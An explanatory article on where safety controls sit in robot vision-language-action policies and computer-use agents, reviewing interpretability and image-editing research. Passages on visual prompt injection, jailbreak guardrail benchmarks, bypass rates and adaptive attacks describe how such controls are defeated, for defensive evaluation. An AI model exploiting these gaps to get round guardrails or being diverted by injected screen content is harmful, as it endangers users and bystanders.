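# Controlling what robots and computer-use agents see versus what they decide

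## Where can a safety control be placed in an agent that sees and acts?

Some AI systems control a robot or a computer as well as producing text. A household robot takes in camera images and an instruction such as "clear the table", then moves its arm. A computer-use agent is a model that operates a computer by reading screenshots and sending clicks and keystrokes. Their mistakes can be hard to undo. The robot can start a fire, and the computer-use agent can delete files or send money to the wrong account.

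Engineers can prevent this in two broad ways. A perception-side control inspects or changes the agent's observation, or the network's internal encoding of it, before a plan or action exists, for example by painting a knife out of the camera image. A decision-side control inspects or changes the plan, the action, or the trained policy that produces them, for example by halting the arm as it reaches for the knife. The distinction blurs at one place in the agent, which following a single cycle of its operation reveals.

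### One cycle of a household robot

General-purpose robots increasingly run on a vision-language-action model (VLA), a neural network that takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot motions. Developers usually start with a vision-language model already trained on images and text from the web, then train it further on recorded robot demonstrations. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) divides a VLA into a visual encoder, a language backbone and an action decoder.

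Suppose the user says "put the can on the stove". The model receives camera images and often readings of the robot's joint positions. The visual encoder turns patches of each image into lists of numbers, called visual features. The language backbone combines these features with the words of the instruction to produce the fused state, and the action decoder turns the fused state into motor commands. In many recent VLAs, the decoder is a separate, smaller network called the action expert. The model in *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) has a backbone of about 4 billion parameters, including 400 million in the visual encoder, and an action expert of 860 million.

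In the two VLAs that Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) studied in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, the action expert receives camera observations only through the backbone, so it cannot recover information the backbone has lost.

The whole cycle fits in one line:

a = π(φ(o), l)

Here o is the observation, φ the visual encoder, l the instruction, and π the policy, meaning everything that turns features and words into the action a. Splitting π into a combining step f and an action step g brings the fused state h into view:

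h = f(φ(o), l), and then a = g(h)

Wen, Yang and colleagues (2026) write a VLA's computation in nearly this form in *SAFE-Dict*. The form is a simplification that leaves out joint readings and earlier images, and in some models h is not a single list of numbers. In π0.5, a widely used VLA, the action expert draws on the backbone at every layer, so the fused state is spread over the whole stack (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026, *Not All Features Are Created Equal*).

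Many VLAs predict a chunk, a short run of future motions, which the robot carries out before the network processes another image. Li and colleagues call this interval a visual "blind spot". A control that inspects these images can't respond to a child who reaches for the stove in the middle of a chunk.

Other household agents plan in language. A general model writes a list of steps, and ready-made skills execute them. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulated home where the planner chooses among 17 skills. Many systems mix the two designs. π0.7 can take its next subtask, such as "open the fridge door", from a second network that writes it in words. The robot system in *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026) hands 14 tasks to an agent based on the language model GPT-6 Astra, and that agent could solve some that the team's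 VLA could not. The difference matters for safety because a person or a second model can read a written plan before anything moves.

### One cycle of a computer-use agent

The same formula covers a computer-use agent, where o is a screenshot and a is a click. OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) named the stages perception, reasoning and action. Suppose the user wants to save a picture of a cat to the desktop. The model receives a screenshot, reasons in text that it should open the browser, and returns a left click at pixel (512, 742). An ordinary program outside the model, often called the harness, performs the click, captures a new screenshot and sends it back. Some agents receive only screenshots, such as the one in *Beyond Task Completion* (2026), which receives them at 1920 by 1080 pixels.

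Since every click passes through the harness, whoever runs the harness can stop a click without modifying the network. Controls there can also miss things. According to *Computer use tool*, Anthropic's documentation for its Claude models, a model may return a click, some typing and a screenshot request as one batch, and an application that asks a human to confirm consequential actions must ask before each one runs. The screen can also change while the model is reasoning. *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (2026) therefore places checks during reasoning, before the harness sends an action, and after the action has run. One check compares the button the agent chose with whatever now occupies that spot.

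### From separate modules to one network

In a classical robot, engineers designed perception, planning and control as separate programs. An object detector might report "gas can, left of the stove", a planner would assemble steps, and a controller would compute the arm's path. People could read what passed from one program to the next, and a safety engineer could attach a rule at that point: no placing step if the object is a gas can and the burner is on. (Not every early robot looked like this. The AEI Team's *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recalls the layered robots of Rodney Brooks, which coupled sensing to action without a central model of the world.)

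A VLA learns the whole path from observation to action jointly. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a study on a UR5 robot arm, treats this as the main break with the modular tradition. *VIGOR-MPC* (2026) describes intermediate designs, some in which a perception module passes waypoints to a classical controller and others in which the controller is partly learned. At the end-to-end extreme, nothing readable passes between the parts, so anyone who wants to intervene between them has to work with activations. φ and π name parts of the architecture, and whether training keeps seeing in φ and deciding in π is a separate, empirical question.

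An activation is the list of numbers that one layer of a network computes for a given input. Activations change with every image and instruction, while the network's weights stay fixed after training. Researchers can record activations and overwrite them. In activation patching, they run the network on two inputs and copy the activation at one layer from one run into the other. If the output changes, that layer carried information that affected it. Interpreting an activation directly is harder because one number may help represent several unrelated concepts.

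A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites an activation as a few active features, many of which people can interpret. Its encoder spreads the activation over a long list of features and sets nearly all of them to zero. Its decoder then rebuilds the activation from the few that remain. The SAE in *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026) has 2,048 features and keeps at most 64:

z = the 64 largest entries of ReLU(E(h − b) + c), and then ĥ = Dz + b

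E and D are the encoder's and decoder's weight matrices, b and c are offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training pushes ĥ towards h. Each column of D is one feature's direction in activation space. Researchers name each feature by looking at what activates it, so the names are human judgements. Because ĥ only approximates h, a control that replaces h with ĥ loses a little of the original.

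Steering means changing an activation while the model runs, with the weights left alone. It needs a concept direction, a direction whose strength tracks the presence of a concept such as "knife". An SAE can supply one. Wen and colleagues take another route: they feed the VLA many sentences that each feature one chosen concept, record the activations, and take the direction along which these vary most. Call that direction u, its strength in the current activation z, and everything else in the activation r, so that h = zu + r. The steered activation is

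h′ = (1 − γ)zu + r

A γ between 0 and 1 suppresses the concept's component, γ = 1 removes it, and a negative γ amplifies it. The remainder r does not change.

### Five places, one gasoline can

| What the control touches | In the notation | Side |
|---|---|---|
| The image | o | Perception |
| The visual features | φ(o) | Perception |
| The fused state | h | Between the two |
| The plan or action | a | Decision |
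| The policy's weights | the parameters of π | Decision |

Wen and colleagues illustrate physical danger with a robot that sets a gasoline container on a lit stove. In their test scene, the instruction mentions the gasoline. Suppose instead that the user says "put the can on the stove", and the one can in view is a gasoline can. A filter that reads only the instruction would let it through, because the danger is visible in the image but not stated in the words.

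A robot might be told to pick up a gasoline can next to a flame. Software can paint over the can in the image before the encoder receives it, which leaves the robot with nothing to pick up. Alternatively, a separate model can inspect the unedited image, recognise the can next to the flame, and refuse the task. If the image is edited, the choice of what to hide matters, because painting over the flame instead would make a dangerous task look ordinary.

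A control on the visual features steers φ(o) and leaves the image unchanged. Suppressing the "can" feature has roughly the same aim as painting the can out of the image. But suppressing "gasoline" could be worse than doing nothing, because the robot may then handle the object like a can of soup. Amplifying "gasoline" makes sense only if the policy has already learned to behave differently around gasoline.

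The fused state h combines the instruction with the image. If the same photograph is paired with "put the can on the stove" and then with "take the can off the stove", h changes even though φ(o) stays the same. Weakening "gasoline" in h may therefore change how the network represents the scene, the action it is about to produce, or both, and it is impossible to tell which from the location alone. This is why the fused state lies between seeing and deciding. SAFE-Dict operates on this state by adding up the strengths of harmful concepts in h, weighted by how dangerous each one is, and suppressing the riskiest only when the total passes a threshold.

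A guardrail is a separate module that inspects an agent's inputs, plans or actions and blocks or corrects the unsafe ones. Once a plan exists, the guardrail can check a written step such as "place the can on the burner" against a rule or with a second model, then either end the task or report the problem to the planner so that it tries again. If a VLA writes no plan, the only output to check is its motion. A safety filter is a controller that changes a commanded motion as little as possible to keep the robot in a set of safe states. It can keep the arm from striking the stove, but if its safe states concern only positions and speeds, it will still let the arm put gasoline on the burner, because setting down a saucepan takes much the same movement. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) built *HazardArena*, a set of test scenes, around this problem, since handing over a toy and handing over a knife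 can be the same motion. One control they test uses a vision-language model to judge the scene and the instruction, and replaces the robot's action with a hold if the model judges them unsafe. So a decision-side control may well need its own camera images.

The last place to put a safety control is in the weights. Developers can retrain the policy to decline hazardous tasks by itself, with no extra module at run time. Chen and colleagues generate demonstrations for this in which the robot approaches the work area, then returns to a safe resting position before the hazard becomes nearly irreversible. Classifying retraining as a decision-side control is somewhat simplified, because retraining can also change the visual encoder, φ. Li and colleagues report that developers typically freeze the encoder or adjust it only lightly, in which case most of the change is in π.

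The same five places exist in a computer-use agent, but not everyone can reach all of them. Anthropic's control starts on the perception side, with classifiers that scan screenshots for visual prompt injection, which is content an outsider places on a screen to divert the agent from its user's task. When the classifiers flag something, they steer the model to check whether the instruction came from the user. OpenAI's guide *Computer use* tells developers to have the agent ask for confirmation immediately before a risky action, which is a decision-side control. OpenAI also changed the weights by training its 2025 agent to refuse many harmful tasks. Only those who hold the weights can reach the features and the fused state, so a business that rents a model over the internet can reach only the screenshots going in and the clicks coming out.

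### Three yardsticks

A safety control can have side effects even when nothing is wrong. The false-positive rate is the share of safe requests or pages that a control wrongly blocks. But an edit to the image or to an activation may block nothing and still spoil the robot's grasp, so a fair test also compares task success on safe requests with and without the control. A check before every motion can also slow the robot's whole control loop. Wang and colleagues measure delay by dividing the agent's running time with a guardrail by its running time without one.

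Reliability is whether a control works on ordinary cases it was not tuned for, such as another brand of can, a dim kitchen or different wording. Two of Wang and colleagues' measures apply here. The bypass rate is the share of unsafe episodes in which the guardrail never intervenes, and the hazard success rate is the share in which the harmful outcome occurs. If there are 100 unsafe episodes, and the guardrail stays inactive in 40 and a fire starts in 25, the bypass rate is 40% and the hazard success rate is 25%. No fire started in at least 15 of the 40 missed episodes, perhaps because the robot dropped the can. A robot's clumsiness can therefore lower the hazard success rate and make a control look better than it is.

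Chen and colleagues account for the robots' clumsiness in two ways. They pair each unsafe scene with a safe one that requires the same skill, such as placing a power bank on a cooktop in one and on a tray in the other. If a robot completes the tray task but leaves the cooktop alone, incompetence alone doesn't explain the difference. They also record how far each episode gets, from the first approach, through a nearly irreversible position, to completion. A robot that drops the gasoline can just above the burner counts as having committed to the hazard, even if no fire follows.

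Ease of circumvention is how easily someone can deliberately defeat the control. Engineers have traditionally treated random faults as a safety problem and deliberate attacks as a security problem, though Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *From bits to atoms* that an accidental reflection and a hostile laser pulse can cause the same failure in a robot's sensors. A control may miss gasoline because the label happens to face the wall, which is a reliability problem, or because someone has pasted a soup label over it, which is circumvention.

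What such a test proves depends on what the attacker is allowed to do. In Wang and colleagues' set-up, the attacker can write any instruction and may know how the agent tends to respond, but cannot rearrange the room or access the agent's activations or weights. Those rules would exclude the soup label. An adaptive attack, which the attacker adjusts to the particular defence, is a harder test, and a low bypass rate against a fixed list of attacks is only a lower limit on what a determined attacker could achieve.

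## Do trained robot policies really separate seeing from deciding?

The robot policies whose internals researchers have examined separate seeing from deciding only partially at best. Some VLAs divide their work between two streams, but one stream both processes the camera images and chooses the goal, while the other produces the movement. The arm may then move to a place it learned in training, even when the object is somewhere else.

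Most of the evidence comes from LIBERO, a simulated benchmark of tabletop tasks. Developers fine-tune a VLA by training it further on a small, specialised set of LIBERO demonstrations, after which it often succeeds in over 90% of episodes. Grant and colleagues describe how fragile this success is. A policy puts a can of alphabet soup into a basket on command, but if the basket moves five centimetres to the left, the soup ends up on the floor. Perhaps the robot never located the basket and only repeated a movement towards where the basket had been in the demonstrations. An observer can't tell which it did if everything stays in its usual place.

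### Replaying one task during another

Grant and colleagues studied five VLAs, plus a small policy without language input as a control, over more than 420,000 rollouts (a rollout is one attempt at a task). Their main tool is activation injection, which extends activation patching from a single input to a whole episode:

1. Run the policy on task A in scene A, and record the activations at chosen layers at every time step.
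2. Put the robot in scene B with the instruction for task B.
3. At each time step, overwrite the live activations at those layers with the recorded ones, and let the rest of the network run.
4. Compare the resulting motion with ordinary runs of both tasks.

π0.5 traced task A's path in 99.6% of 1,968 episodes and completed task B in only 2.6%. This suggests that the recorded activations carried a path through space, which the arm followed regardless of what was in front of it. If they had carried an idea such as "pick up the cup", the robot could have used them to find a cup in scene B.

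The override rate measures how often the motion resembles task A's more than task B's. The headline figures exclude near-ties, where the motion resembles both about equally, and for some models this exclusion changes the rate a great deal.

| Model | Override rate, near-ties left out | Near-ties counted |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| X-VLA | 99.8% | 39.5% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.4% | 77.9% |
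| GR00T N1.5 | 57.0% | 6.7% (compares gripper velocity instead of action) |
| SmolVLA | 52.1% | 52.1% |

The 99.6% is also less surprising than it looks, because the overwritten layers are the last two of the 18 in π0.5's action expert, and almost nothing after them could react to scene B. π0.5 generates each chunk of motion by refining random noise, and when Grant and colleagues reused task A's noise along with its activations, the output matched the recorded action exactly. The experiment shows that the expert's last layers hold a specific movement rather than a goal that later layers would turn into movement, but it can't show that π0.5 ignores the scene when nothing is overwritten.

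In a control test, a random vector of the same size produced task A's motion no more often than chance, so the effect depends on the recording's content and not merely on the disturbance. In another, an equal blend of recorded and live activations still produced task A's motion in 34 of 35 episodes. Grant and colleagues attribute SmolVLA's lower rate to its expert, which repeatedly takes input from the vision-language stream between layers. But their injection replaced only part of each layer's output in SmolVLA, so some of the gap may come from the method.

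They also tried injection on a physical UR10e robot arm, after fine-tuning π0.5 on seven tabletop tasks. With block-stacking activations injected, the arm stacked blocks in 26 of 26 rollouts, although the instruction was to put a plush toy in a bowl. When the instruction was to stack blocks and the toy-task activations were injected, it completed the toy task in 18 of 26 rollouts. In the other eight, it reached for the toy first and departed from the toy task only after failing to grip the soft fabric. Without injection, the arm never switched tasks in 49 rollouts.

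The experimenters then moved the object 10–15 cm from its position during recording. In all 50 rollouts with injection, the arm went to the recorded position and either closed on empty air or picked up whatever block was there. But without injection, and given the ordinary instruction for that task, the same policy reached the moved object. So the replayed activations contain fixed coordinates, while the intact policy, at least on this arm, still used its cameras to compute new ones.

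### The goal in one stream, the movement in the other

π0.5, SmolVLA and GR00T N1.5 each have a vision-language stream and a separate action expert, so Grant and colleagues could disturb one at a time. Injecting into SmolVLA's expert gave an override rate of 78.6%, and the arm typically reached confidently for the wrong place. Injecting into its vision-language stream gave 25.6%, and the arm mostly stalled until time ran out.

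A second experiment tests the goal side more directly. The researchers replaced the instruction with a meaningless string of function words, in scenes that allowed several tasks. With that string, π0.5 completed the intended task in 12 of 150 episodes. They then computed a single direction from runs with the real instruction and added it at an early layer of the vision-language stream. Success rose to 113 of 150, compared with 139 for the real instruction and 6 for a random direction of the same size. Similar edits restored the goal in SmolVLA, X-VLA and GR00T N1.5, but failed in OpenVLA-OFT, which runs image, words and action through one stack of layers.

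This is good evidence that the vision-language stream selects the goal, but the test was easy. The edit restored a task that the policy could already do in that scene, and there was no real instruction to override. Nobody has shown that the same edit would override a user's request for a different task.

The split is also incomplete. Grant and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read the current goal from π0.5's activations. Accuracy peaked at 76.4% in the vision-language stream and reached 66.4% in the action expert. Still, the goal takes shape largely as the network forms the fused state, so an edit to that state meant to change only what the robot sees may also change what it tries to do.

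### How much the instruction counts

Many of these policies need little instruction when the scene already suggests a task. When Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) removed the instructions in *When Vision Overrides Language*, OpenVLA-OFT still completed 69.1% of LIBERO tasks and π0.5 completed 51.7%, compared with about 97% for both with instructions. But both fell to about 10% on LIBERO-Goal, where all ten tasks share one scene. Instructions made even less difference in *LangForce* (2026), where a policy trained without them succeeded in 44.6% of attempts across 24 simulated tasks, compared with 47.8% for the version trained with them.

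When the instruction conflicts with the familiar task, the policy usually does the familiar task. Fang and colleagues kept the LIBERO scenes but changed each instruction to a new but feasible task. π0.5 did the new task in 13.2% of episodes and the scene's original task in 60.9%.

Policies can also ignore negation. When Grant and colleagues put "do not" in front of the task, π0.5 still completed it in 96.7% of 30 episodes, compared with 86.7% under the ordinary instruction. The sample is small, and a policy trained only on demonstrations of things to do has had little chance to learn refusal. Still, adding "do not touch the knife" to such a robot's instructions is unlikely to make it much safer.

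An earlier version of the same study, covering three models, concluded that vision "completely dominates" language. The current version qualifies this, finding that instructions matter when the scene alone does not determine the task. Yin and Zhang (2026), in *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models*, confirm this on LIBERO-Goal. When they gave a modified π0.5 the instruction for a different task, its success rate on the original task fell from 75.59% to 2.88%.

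Yin and Zhang also found that a network can retain the meaning of an instruction but fail to act on it. Rewording familiar commands cut SmolVLA's success rate from 72.0% to 4.47%. In a related model called VLA-Adapter, they ran each reworded command alongside the original, then copied the original's language features into the last block of the action policy. This raised the success rate from 60% to 96%. Other tests indicated that the reworded commands' features still identified the right task, so the failure was mostly in how the action policy used them.

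### When the robot finds the object and reaches elsewhere

In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) present the most serious challenge to the idea that the scene selects the movement. They tested six VLAs on five LIBERO tasks and recorded where the gripper first closed. In one test, they swapped the requested object with another. In a second, they left the scene unchanged and asked for a different object in it.

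OpenVLA-OFT, SmolVLA and TurboVLA went where the scene's usual task required, regardless of the instruction, which fits Grant and colleagues' account. But π0, π0-FAST and, in most episodes, π0.5 went to where the newly requested object had been during training. In these three models, the instruction determines the destination, and the current image often fails to correct it.

Grant and colleagues found that changing the object's name did not significantly change where π0.5's arm finished. Their use of final position as the measure may explain part of this conflict. In the LIBERO set with varied objects, every task ends at the same basket, so the arm's final position can be the same regardless of which object it reached for first.

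Zhang and colleagues then found that π0.5 had neither lost the ability to find a moved object nor left it unused. They tested this by blocking particular connections inside the network, leaving the image and the instruction unchanged. Normally π0.5 reached the moved object in 29 of 200 episodes. The count fell to 0 when they stopped the image tokens from drawing on the instruction, which prevents the network from matching the object's name to a place in the image. It rose to 64 when they instead stopped the action expert from drawing on the instruction directly.

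π0.5 locates the moved object and uses that information to guide the arm, but a direct link from the words to a remembered place usually overrides it. In the original scenes, both guide the arm to the same spot, so a standard test would not reveal the conflict. Blocking the direct link in those scenes still left 199 of 200 reaches successful.

π0 reached the moved object under neither cut, so its ability to find objects by name may really have weakened. *Breaking Lock-In* (2026) proposes a cause of this general kind: fine-tuning on too little data ties a policy to the objects and places in its demonstrations, and limiting how far the visual encoder's weights drift helps to prevent it. Grant and colleagues reject encoder drift as the explanation, because their classifiers could identify the type of prompt from late activations with over 99% accuracy. That is weak evidence, since reading off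 the prompt doesn't show that the network has found the object. The attention measurements made by Zhang and colleagues are more relevant. In π0 and π0-FAST, attention from an object's name had stopped following the object before any LIBERO fine-tuning, while in π0.5 it survived. The fault apparently lies in different places in different models.

### Memorised and general features

If a policy stores particular movements, its activations should contain traces of them. Swann, McGranahan and colleagues looked for these traces by training SAEs on π0.5 and OpenVLA (*Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, 2026).

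The researchers call a feature general if it responds to the same kind of event in many different episodes. One such feature in π0.5 becomes active whenever the gripper grasps or places something, whatever the object or scene. A memorised feature responds to one episode or a narrow group of similar scenes, and often stays active throughout. The researchers labelled 30 features by hand for each dataset and fitted a classifier to four statistics, including the share of episodes in which a feature appears and how long it stays active. They then applied the classifier to thousands of features.

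In the vision-language stream of π0.5 fine-tuned on LIBERO, about 97% of features counted as memorised. For OpenVLA, the figure was above 99%. The figure was lower, at 89%, for π0.5 fine-tuned on DROID, a much more varied collection of real-world robot recordings. The DROID sample that Swann and colleagues analysed contained 1,545 different tasks, compared with 40 in the LIBERO data.

The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. Thirty examples is a small sample, and the classifier can label a feature as memorised just because the event that triggers it is rare. The team also averaged the activations of all image and word tokens at each time step, which may blur information about individual objects. They recommend comparing the figures across models and datasets, and that comparison favours varied training data.

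Grant and colleagues tested whether the amount of fine-tuning data matters. When they cut it to a tenth, the override rate stayed the same, at 54 of 54 episodes. But injection at the last layers almost completely determines the output, so the test was very likely to give this result whatever the amount of data.

Nearly all the policies in these studies learned from narrow data, and every comparison of several architectures was done in simulation. The physical injection results cover one model and one pair of tasks. Grant and colleagues leave open whether π0.7, which had more diverse training, combines skills in new ways or only stores more movements.

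### Consequences for controlling what the robot sees

For the policies described here, it is unsafe to assume that an object missing from the image will have no effect on the robot's behaviour. The case for hiding a hazard from a robot depends on that assumption.

If a policy takes its task from the scene, the objects in view cue a stored movement, so removing one can trigger a different movement. Fang and colleagues came close to testing this when they removed the object that each scene's old task had used. Averaged over three models, the gripper touched the newly requested object in 64.4% of episodes, up from 39.0%, and task success rose from 20% to 40%. Removing one object changed what the robots did with the others. This helped because the old task was the wrong one, but the same removal could have made matters worse if the old task had been the harmless one.

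A policy that takes its destination from the words poses a different problem. Suppose the user asks for the gasoline can, and software paints it out of the image. If the real can stands where such cans stood in training, a policy like π0 might still reach for that spot and pick it up, with nothing in its camera image to show what it is holding. This is a prediction, since none of these studies painted out a hazard, but it follows from where the grippers closed in the tests by Zhang and colleagues.

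Controls on the decision side have a similar problem. A guardrail that reads only the instruction, or infers the goal from the vision-language stream, can identify the right goal and approve it while the expert sends the arm to the wrong place. To catch that error, the guardrail would have to compare the commanded motion with the objects' actual positions.

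## What happens when the image is edited before the agent sees it?

Most research on editing a robot's camera image aims to make the robot more competent, not safer. Engineers paint out distractors (objects irrelevant to the task) so that a robot in a messy kitchen performs more as it would in a tidy one. In cluttered scenes, this often recovers 20 to 40 percentage points of task success. These results don't show that hiding a hazard prevents the robot from misusing it. The hidden object is still on the table, where the arm can hit it, and some policies pick up an object even after software has painted it out.

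### Painting over only what sways the robot

Hancock, Ren and Majumdar (2024), in *Run-time Observation Interventions Make Vision-Language-Action Models More Visually Robust*, introduced an early method called BYOVLA, short for "Bring Your Own VLA". It edits images while the robot is in use and needs neither retraining nor access to the policy's weights. It works in four steps:

1. A vision-language model, GPT-4o, receives the first camera image and the instruction, and lists the objects and background areas that are irrelevant to the task. A segmentation model then finds the pixels belonging to each.
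2. Software perturbs one of these regions at a time, by blurring an object or adding random noise to a background area.
3. The policy produces motions for the original image and for the perturbed one, and the software measures how much they differ.
4. If the difference reaches a threshold, an image editor removes the object and fills the gap with plausible background, which is called inpainting. A background area gets a neutral colour instead, and the software tries new colours until the policy is no longer sensitive to the area.

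The measure in step 3 is:

Δ(r) = (1/KT) Σₖ Σₜ √⟨w(aₖₜ − ãₖₜ), aₖₜ − ãₖₜ⟩

Here r is the region, aₖₜ is the motion at time t in the k-th chunk sampled for the original image, and ãₖₜ is the corresponding motion for the perturbed image. K is the number of sampled chunks, T is the length of a chunk, and w weights the parts of the motion. Hancock and colleagues chose w so that only changes in the gripper's position count, which makes Δ roughly the average distance between the two predicted movements at each step. They set the threshold at 2 mm for objects and 1 mm for backgrounds.

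Δ measures how much an object affects the motion, not how dangerous it is. The edit therefore removes an orange that shifts the motion by 3 mm but leaves in a knife that barely affects it.

The researchers tested BYOVLA on a real arm in a toy kitchen. Octo, a small VLA with 93 million parameters, put a carrot on a plate in 67% of trials when the counter was clear. Adding five irrelevant objects, including an orange and a knife, lowered this success rate by 40 points, and BYOVLA restored it. OpenVLA, with 7 billion parameters, put an eggplant in a pot every time without clutter. Clutter lowered its success rate by 40 points, of which BYOVLA recovered 20 to 25. GPT-4o often overlooked some pot lids on the stove, which probably explains part of the remaining gap. The samples were small, with 30 trials per condition for Octo with added objects and 15 for OpenVLA.

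Painting over every irrelevant region, without first testing its influence, failed to restore Octo's performance. Hancock and colleagues suggest that this is because much of Octo's training data shows kitchens with stray objects in view. An emptied counter with inpainting flaws may have resembled that data less than the cluttered counter did. In one trial, the robot failed when complete removal erased a green knife and a cup, but succeeded when BYOVLA left them in the image. OpenVLA improved about equally with either approach, so the evidence favoring selective editing comes from Octo alone.

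The editing took about two seconds with Octo, and the GPT-4o query added up to three more. In most trials the researchers tested the regions' influence only once, at the start. Repeating the test at every step did not help Octo further, which they suspect is because the tasks were simple and nothing in the scene moved unless the robot moved it. If someone put down a hot pan halfway through a task, GPT-4o's list would be out of date.

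### Newer methods for cluttered scenes

*Overcoming Visual Clutter in Vision Language Action Models via Concept-Gated Visual Distillation* (Song, Kodagoda and colleagues, 2026) presents CGVD, a method that uses the robot's instruction to determine what stays visible. Given "put spoon on towel", CGVD keeps the spoon, the towel and the robot in the image and removes anything else that matches a list of likely clutter, such as spatulas, forks and knives.

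The segmentation model may mistake a spatula for the spoon, so CGVD compares two confidence scores for each candidate. If the model is 0.6 confident that an object is a spoon but 0.9 confident that it is a spatula, the object scores 0.6 − 0.9 = −0.3, which is lower than the real spoon's score. CGVD then inpaints the first frame and reuses the cleaned background for the whole episode, with the live image of the robot pasted on top.

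In simulation, with 18 spoon-like objects on the table besides the spoon itself, CGVD raised π0's success rate from 43.0% to 77.5% over 200 episodes. Much of the gain depended on realistic inpainting, since filling the gaps with a flat average colour raised the rate to only 56.5%. Without the check for mistaken targets, the rate was 65.0%, because the software sometimes erased the spoon.

On a second task, putting a carrot on a plate, policies did consistently worse with CGVD than with no editing. Moderate clutter slightly helped the unedited policies, perhaps because their training scenes were also cluttered. This fits the explanation for Octo's failures, that removing an irrelevant object can still make an image less like the training images.

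CGVD takes about five seconds at the start and adds about a tenth of a second to each later step. It saves time by reusing the cleaned background, but this creates a safety problem. Song and colleagues acknowledge that if someone moves a hidden object, the edited image no longer matches the scene. A hand that reached into a painted-over area would probably disappear from the image too.

*LENS* (Liao, Holladay and colleagues, 2026) again uses GPT-4o to choose the relevant objects, but applies the choice to two kinds of conventional robot software as well as to a VLA. For the VLA, π0.5, LENS inpaints everything GPT-4o did not choose. Adding extra bowls to LIBERO scenes in which the robot had to move one particular bowl cut the success rate from 85% to 50%, and LENS raised it to 69%. The simulator supplied exact object outlines, which a robot in a real kitchen would not have.

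In a test on a real robot that had to pick one plush fruit from six and put it in a bowl, π0.5 succeeded in 2 of 40 attempts without LENS and in 18 of 40 with it. That is a large improvement, but the robot still failed in more than half of its attempts with LENS.

### What the policies need to see

Whether an edit helps depends on how much the policy relied on what the edit removes. In *VLA-Trace*, Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026) measured this reliance by hiding different parts of the image during LIBERO tasks. They filled the hidden area with a background colour, black, or a coarse mosaic that preserves its rough layout. The table gives the drop in success rate, in percentage points, averaged over four sets of tasks.

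| Hidden area and filling | π0.5 | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (success rate) | 86.6% | 69.5% | 96.2% |
| Target object, background colour | −76.5 | −47.8 | −60.3 |
| Target object, black | −45.9 | −16.3 | −47.3 |
| Gripper, background colour | −52.9 | −52.3 | −3.1 |
| Gripper, black | −6.7 | −8.7 | −1.6 |
| Whole robot, background colour | −56.3 | −69.4 | −18.4 |
| Background, black | −25.3 | −30.0 | −27.1 |
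| Background, mosaic | −7.8 | −2.8 | −4.9 |

Blacking out the background lowered every policy's score by at least 25 points, even though the background contains none of the objects the task requires. A mosaic lowered scores far less, so the policies apparently use the general layout of the scene. OpenVLA almost never succeeded when it couldn't see the robot's arm. π0.5 depended mainly on the gripper, and hiding the rest of the arm reduced its score by only 7 points. An edit that accidentally covers the gripper could therefore do more harm than the clutter it was meant to remove.

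The filling matters because a black patch still shows where something is. Hiding π0.5's gripper behind black cost 6.7 points, but blending it into the background cost 52.9. (Suppressing a concept inside the network would leave no patch in the image at all.)

The results for target objects matter most for safety, because a hazard that the user asks for, such as the gasoline can, is itself the target. Hiding the target usually stopped the task, but some policies carried on. In one set of LIBERO tasks, the robot puts a named grocery item into a basket. With the item painted over in a background colour, OpenVLA-OFT still completed 57.0% of these episodes. X-VLA completed 94.2%, compared with 98.6% when the item was visible.

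This result supports the concern that a robot may reach for a hazard after software has hidden it. However, the groceries were harmless, and the flat patches of colour that Shi and colleagues used to hide them may have left a faint outline. X-VLA could have followed that outline or gone to a location learned in training. In either case, hiding the object did not stop the robot from picking it up. π0.5 succeeded in only 13.0% of the same tasks and OpenVLA in 0.3%, so an engineer would have to test each policy separately.

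When a robot has several sensors, an object hidden from one may still be detectable through another. In *See like a Robot*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) gave π0.5 an extra input that records the position of every visible point relative to the gripper. When they masked the positions of the target and the robot in that input but left the colour image intact, success on eight tasks fell only from 52.9% to 42.1%. They did not test painting an object out of the colour image while leaving its position in the other input, but the policy might well still find the object.

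### A hidden object is still an obstacle

Suppose a glass vase stands between the robot and the spoon it has to fetch, and software classifies the vase as irrelevant and paints it out of the image. The policy then receives an image of a clear path and may send the arm into the vase. A VLA usually has no separate record of obstacles that could correct the mistake.

The risk the edit adds depends on what the policy would have done with the unedited image. A policy that steers around visible objects loses the information it needs to avoid the vase. One that repeats a memorised movement might have hit the vase anyway, in which case hiding it changes little.

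One conventional system that Liao and colleagues tested, a task-and-motion planner, shows how to avoid the problem. It searches for a sequence of actions and checks each path for collisions. When LENS drops an object from the planner's list, the robot can no longer pick up or move that object, so the planner has fewer objects to consider. But the planner still checks for collisions with the dropped object, whereas π0.5 has no such check when the same object is painted out of the image.

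Their other system, a controller that plans how to push objects across a table, gets no information about objects that are filtered out. Liao and colleagues suspect that this sometimes removed contacts that mattered. They let GPT-4o revise its choice of objects after each failure, and the controller eventually succeeded in 80% of trials on a real robot. A failed attempt is acceptable with letter-shaped blocks, but it could break the vase.

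None of the tests of image editing for VLAs shows how often hiding objects leads to collisions. Hancock and colleagues chose distractors that did not change the path the arm had to take. Song and colleagues, like Liao and colleagues, report task success for their VLAs but not collisions, so a robot that knocks over a hidden vase and then delivers the spoon could count as a success. None of the three studies hid a hazard to improve safety, so they don't measure whether doing so prevents harm.

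*StageCraft* (Pangaonkar, Rath and colleagues, 2026) avoids the mismatch between image and room by having the robot physically move distractors away before it starts the task. A vision-language model reviews about ten recorded attempts, labelled as successes or failures. It groups the attempts by which objects were present and keeps the groups with the highest success rate. In a new scene, it finds the largest of these groups whose objects are all present and tells the robot to put everything else in a bin. An object that appears in none of the recordings therefore always goes in the bin.

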